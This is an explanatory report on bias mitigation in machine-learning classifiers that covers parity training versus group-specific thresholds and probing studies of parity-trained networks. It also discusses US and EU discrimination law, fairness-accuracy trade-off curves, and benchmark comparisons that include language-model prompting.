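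Features such as country of origin and field of interest predicted sex only weakly (AUC 0.59). Parity training turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women whose other features were more typical of men. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain that the parity-trained classifier favoured subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning, so it penalised women in the fields with the fewest women.

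Most of the 43 were men, as expected from a method meant to help women. The discrimination in the labels was artificial. The case shows that the hair-length problem can occur with real features, but not how common it is.

Parity training raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6% but could not raise it further. Group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% while losing less than 1% in accuracy. The next table gives the same ratio, the disadvantaged group's positive rate as a percentage of the other group's, for five public datasets. The last column shows the ratio that group-specific thresholds reach with the same accuracy as the parity-trained classifier.

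| Dataset | Protected attribute | Ordinary training | Parity training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee turnover | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer turnover | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

On two datasets, parity training slightly worsened the ratio, and on the credit card data it also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues attribute such failures to approximations in the method they tested. Their case against hidden correction also rests on a proof that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to reach a given ratio.

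They conclude that an institution that wants parity should consider using the protected attribute openly. Separate thresholds for each group preserve the ranking of people within it, can be set without taking a favourable decision away from anyone in the disadvantaged group, and are easier for policymakers to understand than a penalty in training.

### Probing networks trained for parity

A person's sex can usually be inferred from a photograph of their face. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) asked how image classifiers reach parity. A neural network might learn to ignore sex, so that its internal representation no longer differs between men and women, or it might learn to separate the sexes more clearly and apply a different standard to each.

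They chose nine CelebA labels and used every ordered pair of them, one as the label to predict and the other as the protected attribute, for a total of 72 experiments. In each, they trained a standard image-recognition network with a parity penalty at 12 values of the mitigation strength λ. They then froze each network and trained a probe to predict the protected attribute from its last layer, the 2,048 numbers from which the network calculates its score.

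Probe accuracy tended to rise with λ, which sets how strongly training pushes for parity, in 71 of the 72 experiments, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The one falling trend was not significant. When the network was trained to predict the label "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, the probe's accuracy at predicting sex rose by more than eight points to 98%.

The 72 experiments reuse the same photographs and labels, so they provide less evidence than 72 independent experiments would. But the pattern also appeared with a smaller network, with massaging instead of a penalty, and on FairFace, another collection of photographs, though it was sometimes weaker. The likely reason is that a network has to tell the groups apart before it can raise one group's scores and lower the other's.

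### A network with two heads

A probe cannot show whether a network uses information about sex, so Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that openly relies on inferred sex. It has two outputs, or heads, calculated from the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the label, and the other, g, predicts sex, with values close to 1 for men and 0 for women. The final score combines them:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

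A photograph gets a yes if F is above zero. The researchers tried many values of a₁ and a₂ on separate validation data and kept the most accurate pair that met the chosen limit on the parity gap. If a₁ is 1.2 and a₂ is −0.7, for example, a man gets a yes when f is above −0.5 and a woman only when f is above 0.7. Using the combined score is therefore equivalent to using two thresholds, except that the network infers which one applies.

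Both heads are weighted sums of the same 2,048 numbers, so the developer can add their weights together to get a network with a single output. The finished network has the same design as one trained with a parity penalty, and it works at least as well. When the researchers required the parity gap to shrink by 80%, the two-headed network succeeded on all eight tasks they tried with sex as the protected attribute, while massaging succeeded on four and the penalty on one.

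Next, they chose a₁ and a₂ to reproduce the penalty-trained networks' decisions rather than to achieve parity. On the "attractive" task, the imitation disagreed with the original about as often as two penalty-trained networks that differed only in their random seed disagreed with each other. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g from a penalty-trained network's score recovered an ordinary network's decisions, with about the same error as retraining.

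### Swapping the inferred sex

Lohaus and colleagues used the imitation to run a version of the attribute-flip test. For each photograph, they kept f and replaced g with the typical value for the other sex. This changed about 30% of decisions for the networks closest to parity on the "attractive" task, while retraining with another seed changed only about 7%. For massaging, the swap changed up to 35% of decisions.

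The result was inconclusive on the smile-recognition task. The penalty reduced the parity gap only from 15 points to 10, and the swap changed few decisions. The small reduction helps explain the few changes, because the swap affects people whose f lies between the two implied thresholds. If men's and women's scores have similar distributions in that range, the share of people there roughly equals the reduction in the parity gap. A five-point reduction should therefore flip decisions for about 5% of people, fewer than the 7% whose decisions changed with retraining on the other task.

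A network that closes a large gap by shifting scores according to sex inevitably flips many decisions. The important finding is how well such a shift reproduces the network's decisions.

The test is also limited because the researchers swapped a number in the imitation and did not alter the photographs or test the penalty-trained network directly. Jung and colleagues did edit photographs, and in their blond-hair experiment, reweighing nearly halved the share of classifications that changed with apparent sex. Their task and method were different, but the result is a reason not to assume that all mitigation makes a classifier more dependent on the protected attribute.

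### Is a parity-trained network guilty of disparate treatment?

Lohaus and colleagues argue that training a network for parity can be disparate treatment when the network infers sex from other features, and that many uses of such networks are probably unlawful in the United States. They start from the claim that a parity-trained network behaves like one that openly adjusts scores by sex. Their experiments support this part of the argument, though the match is imperfect. Some imitations of other networks and tasks were less accurate than retraining. Even on the "attractive" task, retraining changes so many decisions that, as they concede, they can't identify a particular person whose outcome was decided by sex and can only say that some people probably suffered disparate treatment.

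The claim is also limited to the methods and data the researchers tested. They did not test learned fair representations, which aim to remove information about sex, and they expect those methods to give different results. In tabular data, the features may reveal sex only weakly, as in the admissions records. The classifier then shifts scores according to features that correlate with sex, and the comparison with separate thresholds for men and women is less exact.

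The next step in the argument is that the openly adjusted network treats men and women differently. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, bars employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes in employment-related tests. It should not matter that the network infers sex from a photograph instead of reading it from a form, since a human interviewer who discriminates by appearance does the same. Lohaus and colleagues also cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a Supreme Court case in which the plaintiffs argued that officials had used location as a stand-in for race.

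A defender of the network could reply that people with the same value of f are not comparable, because f in these experiments comes from ordinary training on the recorded labels. If those labels understate women's ability, a woman and a man with equal scores are not equally able, and a shift in her favour corrects an error. The existence of an f proves nothing either, because one can subtract a multiple of inferred sex from any classifier's score and call the result "unadjusted".

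Lohaus and colleagues accept this reply only in "very narrow" circumstances, where the labels do not measure performance directly and are known to be biased. Those circumstances may be more common than they suggest, because people often use bias mitigation when they suspect the labels are biased. But suspicion alone would not show that the adjustment is the right size.

The last step in the argument is that two systems that systematically behave the same way treat people the same, whatever happens inside them. Employers seldom admit to discrimination, so US courts accept indirect evidence. In *Troupe v. May Department Stores*, a pregnancy discrimination case, an appeals court described such evidence as a pattern of better treatment for similarly situated employees who lack the protected characteristic. Lohaus and colleagues apply the same standard to neural networks.

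This is the easiest step to dispute, because disparate treatment usually depends on intent. Joshua Kroll and co-authors, whose work Lohaus and colleagues discuss, considered it safer to design non-discrimination into an algorithm from the start than to adjust scores afterwards by race or sex. The reply is that this distinction seemed convincing only while nobody knew what the trained network was doing. The legal scholar Jason Bent goes further than Lohaus and colleagues, arguing that training with race data and any fairness constraint shows intent to treat races differently. Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, argues that using a protected attribute can sometimes be acceptable even at the moment of decision, because intent is what matters.

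Two rules can agree on every applicant in a test set and still differ on other applicants. If every woman in the hiring data had long hair and every man had short hair, a bonus for women and a bonus for long hair would give identical decisions on that data, but the two rules would treat a short-haired woman differently.

For this reason, some researchers define equal treatment by how a classifier reaches its decisions. A chapter of *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes calculating each feature's contribution to each prediction, for example with Shapley values, and testing whether a second classifier can predict group membership from these contributions. The hair-length rule would fail this test because experience contributes more to men's scores and hair contributes more to women's. But hiring on experience alone would also fail, since men in the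 simulation have more experience. The definition therefore detects hidden correction but also rules out practices that many people would regard as equal treatment.

Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets, and it is well supported as a description of how those networks behave. It is much less certain whether a court would call the behaviour disparate treatment, and none of the court cases they cite concerns machine learning.

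### What other probes have found

If a network uses information about sex to achieve parity, a probe that detects sex in the network may be a sign that mitigation has worked rather than failed. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, found no simple relation between fairness and explainability. They trained a language model to identify five medical occupations from online biographies and applied five mitigation methods. The group gap in the table is the difference between men and women in F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms.

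| Method | Probe accuracy for gender | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 93.2% | 2.0 |
| Oversampling the smaller group | 96.6% | 3.7 |
| Replacing gendered words and names | 65.4% | 4.2 |
| Extra weight on the worst-served group | 98.2% | 2.2 |
| Penalty on overconfident scores | 96.0% | 1.0 |
| Less weight on predictably easy cases | 96.2% | 1.9 |

Replacing gendered words made gender hardest to recover, but the resulting model had the widest gap. The model with the narrowest gap encoded gender more clearly than the unmitigated one. The gaps differ by only a few points on a test set of 1,000 biographies, so the ranking may not be reliable.

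In a second experiment, the researchers removed all male nurses and psychologists and all female surgeons, dentists and physicians from the training data. The unmitigated model and three of the mitigated ones then failed to recognise any male nurses. The model trained on neutral words had an F1 of 61.5 for male nurses, and its overall gap between men and women was only 0.4 points. Removing information about gender can therefore help a great deal when gender is a misleading shortcut, even though it didn't help with the ordinary data.

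Training a classifier against an adversary may not remove all information about the protected attribute. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict age from gene activity in mice, while training an adversary to infer attributes such as sex and tissue type from the network's internal representation. The adversary got worse at this during training, but a new probe trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Stronger adversarial training usually reduced this information without eliminating it. An adversary's failure shows only that this particular adversary could not recover the information. Because the study used mouse data, it is a warning about the technique and not evidence about decisions on people.

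Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, seem to contradict this. They trained an attacker to infer race or sex from a classifier's outputs on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Before mitigation, the attacker's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in the two groups, was between 57% and 79%. After adversarial debiasing, it was close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, but the classifiers also became less accurate.

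The attacker saw only the classifier's outputs, not its internal representation. For yes-or-no decisions, Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the best possible attack has a balanced accuracy of:

½ × (1 + parity gap)

For the ten applicants' original gap of 0.4, this gives 70%, which matches the 30% balanced error rate for guessing their sex from the employer's decisions. When the parity gap is zero, the decisions provide no information about anyone's sex, so the attack's failure also measures parity.

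These results are compatible with those of Lohaus and colleagues. A two-headed network can identify sex almost perfectly in its last layer and use that information to make decisions that reveal nothing about sex. To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks did this by editing the race and gender directions in language models, which shrank the gaps in interview rates.

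### US policy since 2025

US employers have long faced conflicting legal demands, because adjusting test scores by race to avoid a disparate impact claim is itself disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it.

Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate-impact liability. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using it as far as possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office objected to the guidelines because they allow liability without regard to intent and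 push employers towards race-based decisions. In the office's view, the law forbids only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.

Other agencies took similar steps:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
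- The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that it will no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they effectively require companies to decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
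- By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the 80% rule.

None of these steps repeals Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact. Courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's interpretation. But employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation over a parity gap, while the ban on separate cutoff scores remains. The argument that disparate-impact rules push employers into race-based decisions also counts against parity penalties, which adjust decisions until the groups' rates match. A developer who adds such a penalty to a hiring classifier today probably takes a greater legal risk than in 2022, when Lohaus and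 colleagues already thought that such methods needed legal reform.

US law may also encourage developers to choose the less transparent and less accurate form of correction. Courts can easily recognise and condemn separate thresholds. A parity penalty has a similar effect but is harder to detect, and if the proxies are weak, it can also harm qualified women who resemble men.

### More latitude in EU law

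Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law gives more latitude for correcting indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate impact. But in *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers could still choose a man for reasons specific to him.

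A fixed bonus for women inside a classifier is closer to the rule the court rejected than to the one it accepted. A system in which a person reviews each borderline candidate individually would be easier to defend. But both court cases concerned choices between equally qualified candidates, so they do not settle whether an employer may correct a score that it has good reason to think underrates women.

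### Discrimination or remedy?

Even if the law allows employers to use group membership to correct for injustice, whether they should is a moral question. One common objection is that a just society would ignore race and sex, so employers should ignore them now. Fazelpour and Lipton reply that making the actual world match an ideal one in a single respect does not always bring it closer to the ideal overall. Ignoring race after a history of unequal treatment may preserve the effects of that treatment.

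Demographic parity has been criticized for ignoring why groups differ. In US higher education, white students are over-represented compared with Black students, and Asian students compared with white students. Both differences violate demographic parity. But Black students' under-representation stems from well-documented discrimination, whereas Asian students are over-represented despite having faced discrimination. A method that forces all three rates to match treats the two differences as the same problem, but a decision-maker has to know why a gap exists before deciding whether to close it.

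On this view, whether an adjustment is a remedy or discrimination can depend on what caused the gap in scores. If an employer's own managers have underrated women, adding points to women's scores corrects the employer's error. If the gap comes from unequal schooling, it is less clear that the employer has a duty or a right to correct it at the expense of male applicants who had no part in causing it. Fazelpour and Lipton do not offer a formula for dividing this responsibility, and they doubt that any fairness metric could supply one.

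Their approach requires evidence that employers often lack. Disagreements about the size of a correction are easier to settle when the correction is visible. An applicant can ask an employer to justify a five-point bonus for women. But applicants whom a classifier rejects for having short hair or specialising in machine learning will probably never learn that a correction for sex was the reason.

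## Mitigation strength and the cost in accuracy

Most bias-mitigation methods have a setting that controls the size of the correction. It can be the weight λ on a penalty, a limit on the gap between groups, or a repair level between 0 and 1 for methods that change the data. At a repair level of 0.5, for example, the disparate impact remover moves each value halfway to its fully repaired value. Developers can run a method at many settings and plot accuracy against unfairness to get a curve for that method. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, shows the best accuracy that any classifier can reach at each level of unfairness.

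### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. A calibrated classifier gives 60 people in group A a score of 0.8 and the other 40 a score of 0.3. In group B, 30 people score 0.8 and 70 score 0.3. Because the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the people who score 0.8 in each group would repay, as would 30% of those who score 0.3.

A lender who accepts everyone with a score of 0.8 can expect 149 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 74.5%. The parity gap is 30 points. To narrow it, the lender can accept more people from group B, but those remaining each have a 30% chance of repaying. Accepting one of them is right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for rejecting them, so each extra acceptance lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4. Rejecting someone who scores 0.8 lowers it by 0.6.

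| Decision rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Parity gap | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone who scores 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 74.5% |
| Accept 15 more from B | 60 | 45 | 15 points | 71.5% |
| Accept 30 more from B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 68.5% |
| Accept 15 more from B and 15 fewer from A | 45 | 45 | 0 | 67.0% |
| Accept 30 fewer from A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 65.5% |

The first three rules are on the trade-off curve. The fourth is the best way to reach parity if the lender can fund only 90 loans. The fifth is levelling down, and here it is also the least accurate of the three ways to reach parity.

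The curve is a straight line in this example because every extra person the lender accepts has the same score. In most populations the scores are more spread out, and the lender would start with people just below the threshold. Accepting someone who scores 0.49 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.02. Closing the first few points of the gap therefore usually reduces accuracy only slightly, while closing the last few reduces it the most.

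When the lender accepts 30 more people from group B, accuracy for that group drops from 73% to 61%, while accuracy for group A stays at 76%. But group B also gets twice as many loans, so its lower accuracy does not necessarily mean it is worse off. Whether it is worse off depends partly on what happens to the 21 or so extra borrowers who are likely to default.

The correction that loses the least accuracy can depend on the fairness metric. Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates among people who would repay, which are initially 80% in group A and 53% in group B. The most accurate way to equalise them is to reject 20 people from group A who score 0.8, which leaves an accuracy of 68.5%. Raising group B's rate to 80% would require accepting 40 more people and lower accuracy to 66.5%. A developer who wanted equal opportunity with the smallest loss of accuracy would therefore level down, lowering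 group A's rate instead of raising group B's.

### Why equal values of λ are not comparable

Suppose a training procedure minimises the error rate plus λ times the parity gap. In the loan example, narrowing the gap by one point adds 0.2 points to the error rate. The procedure therefore closes the whole gap if λ is above 0.2, and leaves it unchanged if λ is below 0.2, because the extra errors would outweigh the reduction in the gap. Raising λ from 0.19 to 0.21 has a large effect, but raising it from 0.21 to 10 has none.

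If the penalty uses the square of the gap instead, the gap shrinks gradually. Once λ exceeds one third, the remaining gap is 0.1/λ. With λ at 1, the squared penalty leaves a gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 70.5%, while the unsquared penalty reaches parity with an accuracy of 68.5%. Both results are on the same trade-off curve, so neither procedure is better.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the two terms. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) divides the prediction loss and the fairness penalty each by the size of its gradient, so that neither dominates because of scale alone. λ runs from 0 to 1 in this method, while many other methods allow any positive number.

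Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, avoid the problem by comparing methods at the same level of unfairness. They run each method at a range of strengths, discard the results that exceed a chosen limit, and report the best performance among the rest. Some methods have no result at strict limits. In their experiments with ten methods, the methods that change the data often failed to reach low levels of unfairness even at very high strengths.

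### Why group-specific thresholds are the most accurate

Lipton and colleagues prove that no classifier is more accurate under a limit on the parity gap than one with a separate threshold for each group. Let p be the probability that a person's label is positive, given all their features and their group. Accepting the person is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so accepting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by:

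p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Once the lender has decided how many people to accept from each group, it gets the highest total by accepting those with the highest p in that group. This is equivalent to setting a threshold on p for each group. The permitted gap affects only how many people the lender accepts from each group, and therefore the thresholds.

The same reasoning works for the 80% rule. It also works when the number of places is fixed, or when nobody in the disadvantaged group may lose a favourable decision.

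If a classifier that does not use group membership accepts the same number of people from each group as the thresholds do, it can be as accurate as the thresholds but not more accurate. This is because, where the two disagree, the people whom only the thresholds accept have, on average, at least as high a p as those whom only the classifier accepts.

In the loan example, a blind classifier that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the groups. It can reach parity only by ignoring the scores, for instance by accepting everyone, which gives an accuracy of 52.5%. Suppose it also uses a proxy, a feature that 80% of group B and 20% of group A have, whatever their score. Of the people who score 0.3, 64 have this feature. If the classifier accepts 40 of them at random, about 35 will be from group B and five from group A. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 65%, and accuracy is 66.5%, two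 points lower than with separate thresholds.

A stronger proxy would reduce this difference, which helps explain why the networks Lohaus and colleagues trained encoded the protected attribute more clearly as λ rose.

The proof assumes that p is the true probability, which a real classifier can only estimate. A mitigation method might produce better scores than ordinary training, and adjusting thresholds cannot fix a poor ranking. The proof also treats every error as equally bad. A lender who loses more from a default than from rejecting someone who would have repaid would set both thresholds higher, though Lipton and colleagues show that the best rule would still have one threshold per group.

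### Thresholds on a strong model

A developer can train the most accurate model available and then choose a threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt tested this approach in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). Defrance and colleagues summarise the result as showing that methods that change the data or the training never achieve a better trade-off than group-specific thresholds applied to a model on the trade-off curve. Cruz and Hardt found that this held in practice for most such models.

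In experiments by Defrance and colleagues, group-specific thresholds worked well on a task with US census data about public health coverage. The unmitigated neural network had an accuracy of 78.8%. The researchers set three limits on unfairness across combinations of protected attributes. Group-specific thresholds kept accuracy at 78.3% under the strictest limit and at 78.8% under the other two. Exponentiated gradient reduction reached only 72.3% under all three.

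Thresholds did much worse when the researchers evaluated scores instead of decisions. The AUC, which measures how well scores rank people, was 81.2% for the unmitigated network but below 70% after thresholding, because yes-or-no decisions don't rank people within the accepted or rejected group. Penalties designed for scores kept the AUC at about 81%. Thresholds may therefore be the wrong choice if a human decision-maker will see the score.

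### Seventeen methods compared

Mitigation can reduce accuracy much more in practice than theory requires. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Only 12 of the 17 are distinct methods, and the other five are extra settings of those. The researchers applied all 17 to seven types of model and ran each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times.

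They used 11 measures of predictive performance, including accuracy, and four measures of group fairness. Averaged over these measures:

- Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, from 42% to 66% depending on the measure.
- Fairness rose significantly in 46% of cases, from 24% to 59% depending on the measure.
- Both fell in 25% of cases.

No method was best everywhere. The most successful one beat the others in 30% of cases.

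These percentages are shares of cases and do not measure how much performance fell. Chen and colleagues classify 42% of cases as large falls in performance, but they judge size relative to the variation between runs. If accuracy typically varies by 0.3 points from run to run, a fall of 0.24 points counts as large. The 46% is also an average over four fairness measures, and a method that targets one of them may not improve the others. Even so, a developer who applies a standard method without checking the result has a considerable chance of making the classifier both less accurate and less fair.

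When one outcome is much more common, mitigation can harm a classifier without lowering its accuracy much. In the Bank dataset, for example, always predicting "no" is right 87.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured recall (the share of a class that the model finds) and precision (the share of its predictions of that class that are correct) for each class. An advertiser with a fixed budget who wants to reach people on low incomes needs high precision for that class, but most fairness studies do not report it.

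### A baseline of random changes

Any method can close a gap by making the classifier worse. Fairea, a program that Max Hort and co-authors introduced in 2021, provides a comparison that shows whether a method does better than that. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the program works in three steps:

1. Take the unmitigated model's predictions and replace a random 10% of them with the most common label in the data. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.
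2. Plot accuracy against unfairness at each step and join the points. At 100%, everyone gets the same decision and there is no gap.
3. Plot the mitigated model on the same graph. If it is fairer but less accurate than the original, it is a good trade-off if it lies above the line and a poor one if it lies below.

Models that are both more accurate and fairer than the original are "win-win", and those that are worse on both measures are "lose-lose". Models that are more accurate but less fair are an "inverted trade-off".

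In the loan example, 105 of the 200 people would repay, so "yes" is the more common label. Changing half of the decisions to "yes" at random halves the gap and lowers accuracy to 63.5%. Accepting 15 more people from group B also halves the gap, but with an accuracy of 71.5%. Changing every decision to "yes" gives parity with an accuracy of 52.5%. By this standard, even rejecting 30 people from group A is a good trade-off, with an accuracy of 65.5%. Fairea can therefore identify useless methods, but a good result does not mean that a method is close to the best possible curve.

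Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight conventional methods on Adult and other datasets in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. The table shows how much methods can differ, using some of their results for sex, averaged over four types of classifier. The fourth column estimates the accuracy that random changes would give if they left the same gap, given that 75.2% of people in the data have low incomes.

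| Method | Parity gap | Accuracy | Accuracy of random changes | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 18.1 points | 84.9% | 84.9% | 9.6 points |
| MirrorFair | 13.0 points | 84.7% | 82.2% | 4.3 points |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 10.5 points | 82.6% | 80.8% | 3.7 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 4.8 points | 84.1% | 77.8% | 21.8 points |
| Reject-option classification | 3.6 points | 77.6% | 77.1% | 15.7 points |

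Adversarial debiasing closed almost three quarters of the parity gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Reject-option classification narrowed the gap slightly more but was hardly better than random changes. Both methods widened the equal-opportunity gap. A plot of accuracy against the parity gap would make adversarial debiasing appear to have almost no drawbacks, because it would not show the equal-opportunity gap.

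### Estimating the best possible curve

A better benchmark than random changes would be the trade-off curve itself. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate it from two facts about each person, their group and the probability that their label is positive. For demographic parity, the best thresholds at strength λ are:

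advantaged group: 1/2 + λ / (2 × group's share of the population)

disadvantaged group: 1/2 − λ / (2 × group's share of the population)

In the loan example, each group is half of the population, so the thresholds are 0.5 + λ and 0.5 − λ. Group B's threshold reaches 0.3 when λ is 0.2, the value at which the penalty on the gap first had an effect. The shift is larger for smaller groups, because each decision changes a small group's acceptance rate more, which makes more decisions worth changing. If group B were 20% of the population, a λ of 0.1 would lower its threshold by 0.25 and raise group A's by about 0.06.

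The formula for equal opportunity is different, so the same λ produces different thresholds. This is another reason not to compare values of λ, even within one method.

Sharma and colleagues use part of the data to set the thresholds and the rest to estimate the error rate and the gap. They then search over λ to trace the curve. In their tests on simulated data, photographs and the Adult dataset, the estimated curve had a lower error rate than exponentiated gradient reduction and two newer methods, OxonFair and Fairret, at the same level of unfairness.

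Only MIFPO, another program for estimating the curve, gave lower error rates. Sharma and colleagues argue that it calculates a different, more variable bound that possibly no classifier can reach. They also found that many methods had higher error rates than necessary even without a fairness constraint. Part of the gap between a method and the best curve may therefore come from ordinary training problems such as overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

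For the Adult dataset, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers estimated them with a logistic regression. The resulting curve shows the best results that can be achieved with that model's probabilities if they are correct. A more accurate model could have a better curve.

#### The shape of the curve

Xu studied the trade-off between fairness and predictive information for equalized odds, measuring unfairness by how much a prediction reveals about someone's group once the true label is known. This measure is zero when equalized odds holds. Xu proves that if a developer can choose at random between two classifiers, each further reduction in unfairness along the best trade-off curve requires giving up at least as much predictive information as the one before.

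On the Bank data, reducing unfairness removed little of the model's predictive information at first, but the loss grew steeply as unfairness approached zero. Allowing a very small fairness violation preserved nearly all of that information.

Xu also increased the strength of several methods in steps. Xu's own method moved fairly smoothly along the trade-off curve. FairDRO, which gives extra weight to the worst-served group, sometimes produced less fair classifiers as its strength increased, and InfoFair lost much of its predictive value at some settings. A higher setting therefore may not produce a fairer classifier, and testing only one setting can be misleading.

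#### Use in court

The distance from the curve can matter in disparate-impact cases under Title VII. If an employer defends a practice as a business necessity, the workers have to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer about as well. Most workers can't afford to train an alternative to a large commercial model.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, offer a less resource-intensive way to show that an alternative exists. They derive a formula for an upper limit on the prediction loss along the trade-off curve, given the parity gap. The workers' experts would train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to the results and extrapolate to a model as large as the employer's. They would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the sizes of the employer's model and its training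 set. If the employer's model has a higher loss than the formula gives for the same gap, a better alternative probably exists.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on simulated data, where it held even when some of its assumptions were false. The formula also measures loss, which depends on the model's probabilities as well as its decisions, so an employer could reply that the proposed alternative has a lower loss but makes no better hiring decisions.

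### Is the cost in criminal justice overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute critics' claim that fairness constraints in criminal justice harm the public by leading courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Using the COMPAS data, they trained a series of models with progressively smaller parity gaps. Between the most accurate model and the one closest to parity, accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and 4.51% for everyone else.

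Accuracy here appears to mean agreement with COMPAS's own high-risk and low-risk ratings, since this dataset does not record who reoffended. The large loss of accuracy therefore may not mean worse predictions of reoffending. The loss is also largest in the group whose ratings changed most, as in the loan example.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then used a second dataset that records whether people were arrested again within two years. Their use of the term "false positive" is inconsistent, but their discussion suggests that the figures mean the following:

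| | Most accurate model | Model closest to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly rated high-risk | 63 | 2 |
| Others wrongly rated high-risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black people wrongly rated low-risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated low-risk | 124 | 171 |

The total number of errors rose from 321 to 424, because wrong high-risk ratings fell by 87, almost to zero, while wrong low-risk ratings rose by 190. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. Whether the change is harmful overall depends on how one weighs having fewer people wrongly rated high-risk, who might have been refused bail or parole, against having more people rated low-risk who were arrested again.

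Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue mainly that arrests are a biased measure of crime, so a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting violence. The measured loss remains, but if they are right, it does not necessarily represent a danger to the public.

They also cite research by Emily Black and co-authors on "model multiplicity", the finding that many equally accurate models can have different disparities. Some of these models will be fairer than the one in use and just as accurate. Defrance and colleagues mention a similar result by Islam, Pan and Foulds, who improved fairness without losing accuracy just by choosing training settings sensibly.

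Such improvements are possible only for a model not yet on the trade-off curve. In the loan example, no rule using the same information can have a smaller gap at 74.5% accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own models became less accurate as the gap narrowed, so multiplicity does not negate the loss of accuracy they measured.

An earlier study of US mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai shows a similar pattern. Exponentiated gradient reduction cut the difference in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 points. Overall accuracy fell by about three points, but accuracy for Black applicants fell by 15 points. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals for other applicants rose by 6%. Accuracy here means agreement with lenders' past decisions, so some of the "errors" are loans that a less biased lender might have approved.

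### Comparison with language models

Developers can also give a language model a person's record as text and ask for a prediction. Li and colleagues compared this approach, mainly using GPT-4o-mini, with conventional classifiers on six tasks from three datasets. The eight mitigation methods for the language model worked mostly by choosing which 16 labelled examples to put in the prompt, for instance an equal number from each group.

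The table shows three of the tasks. Each cell gives accuracy, then the parity gap in points. The mitigated figures are averages over eight methods.

| | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | Credit default (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, unmitigated | 84.9%, 18.1 | 64.6%, 28.7 | 81.3%, 2.1 |
| Conventional, mitigated | 83.4%, 10.8 | 64.0%, 11.6 | 81.0%, 1.2 |
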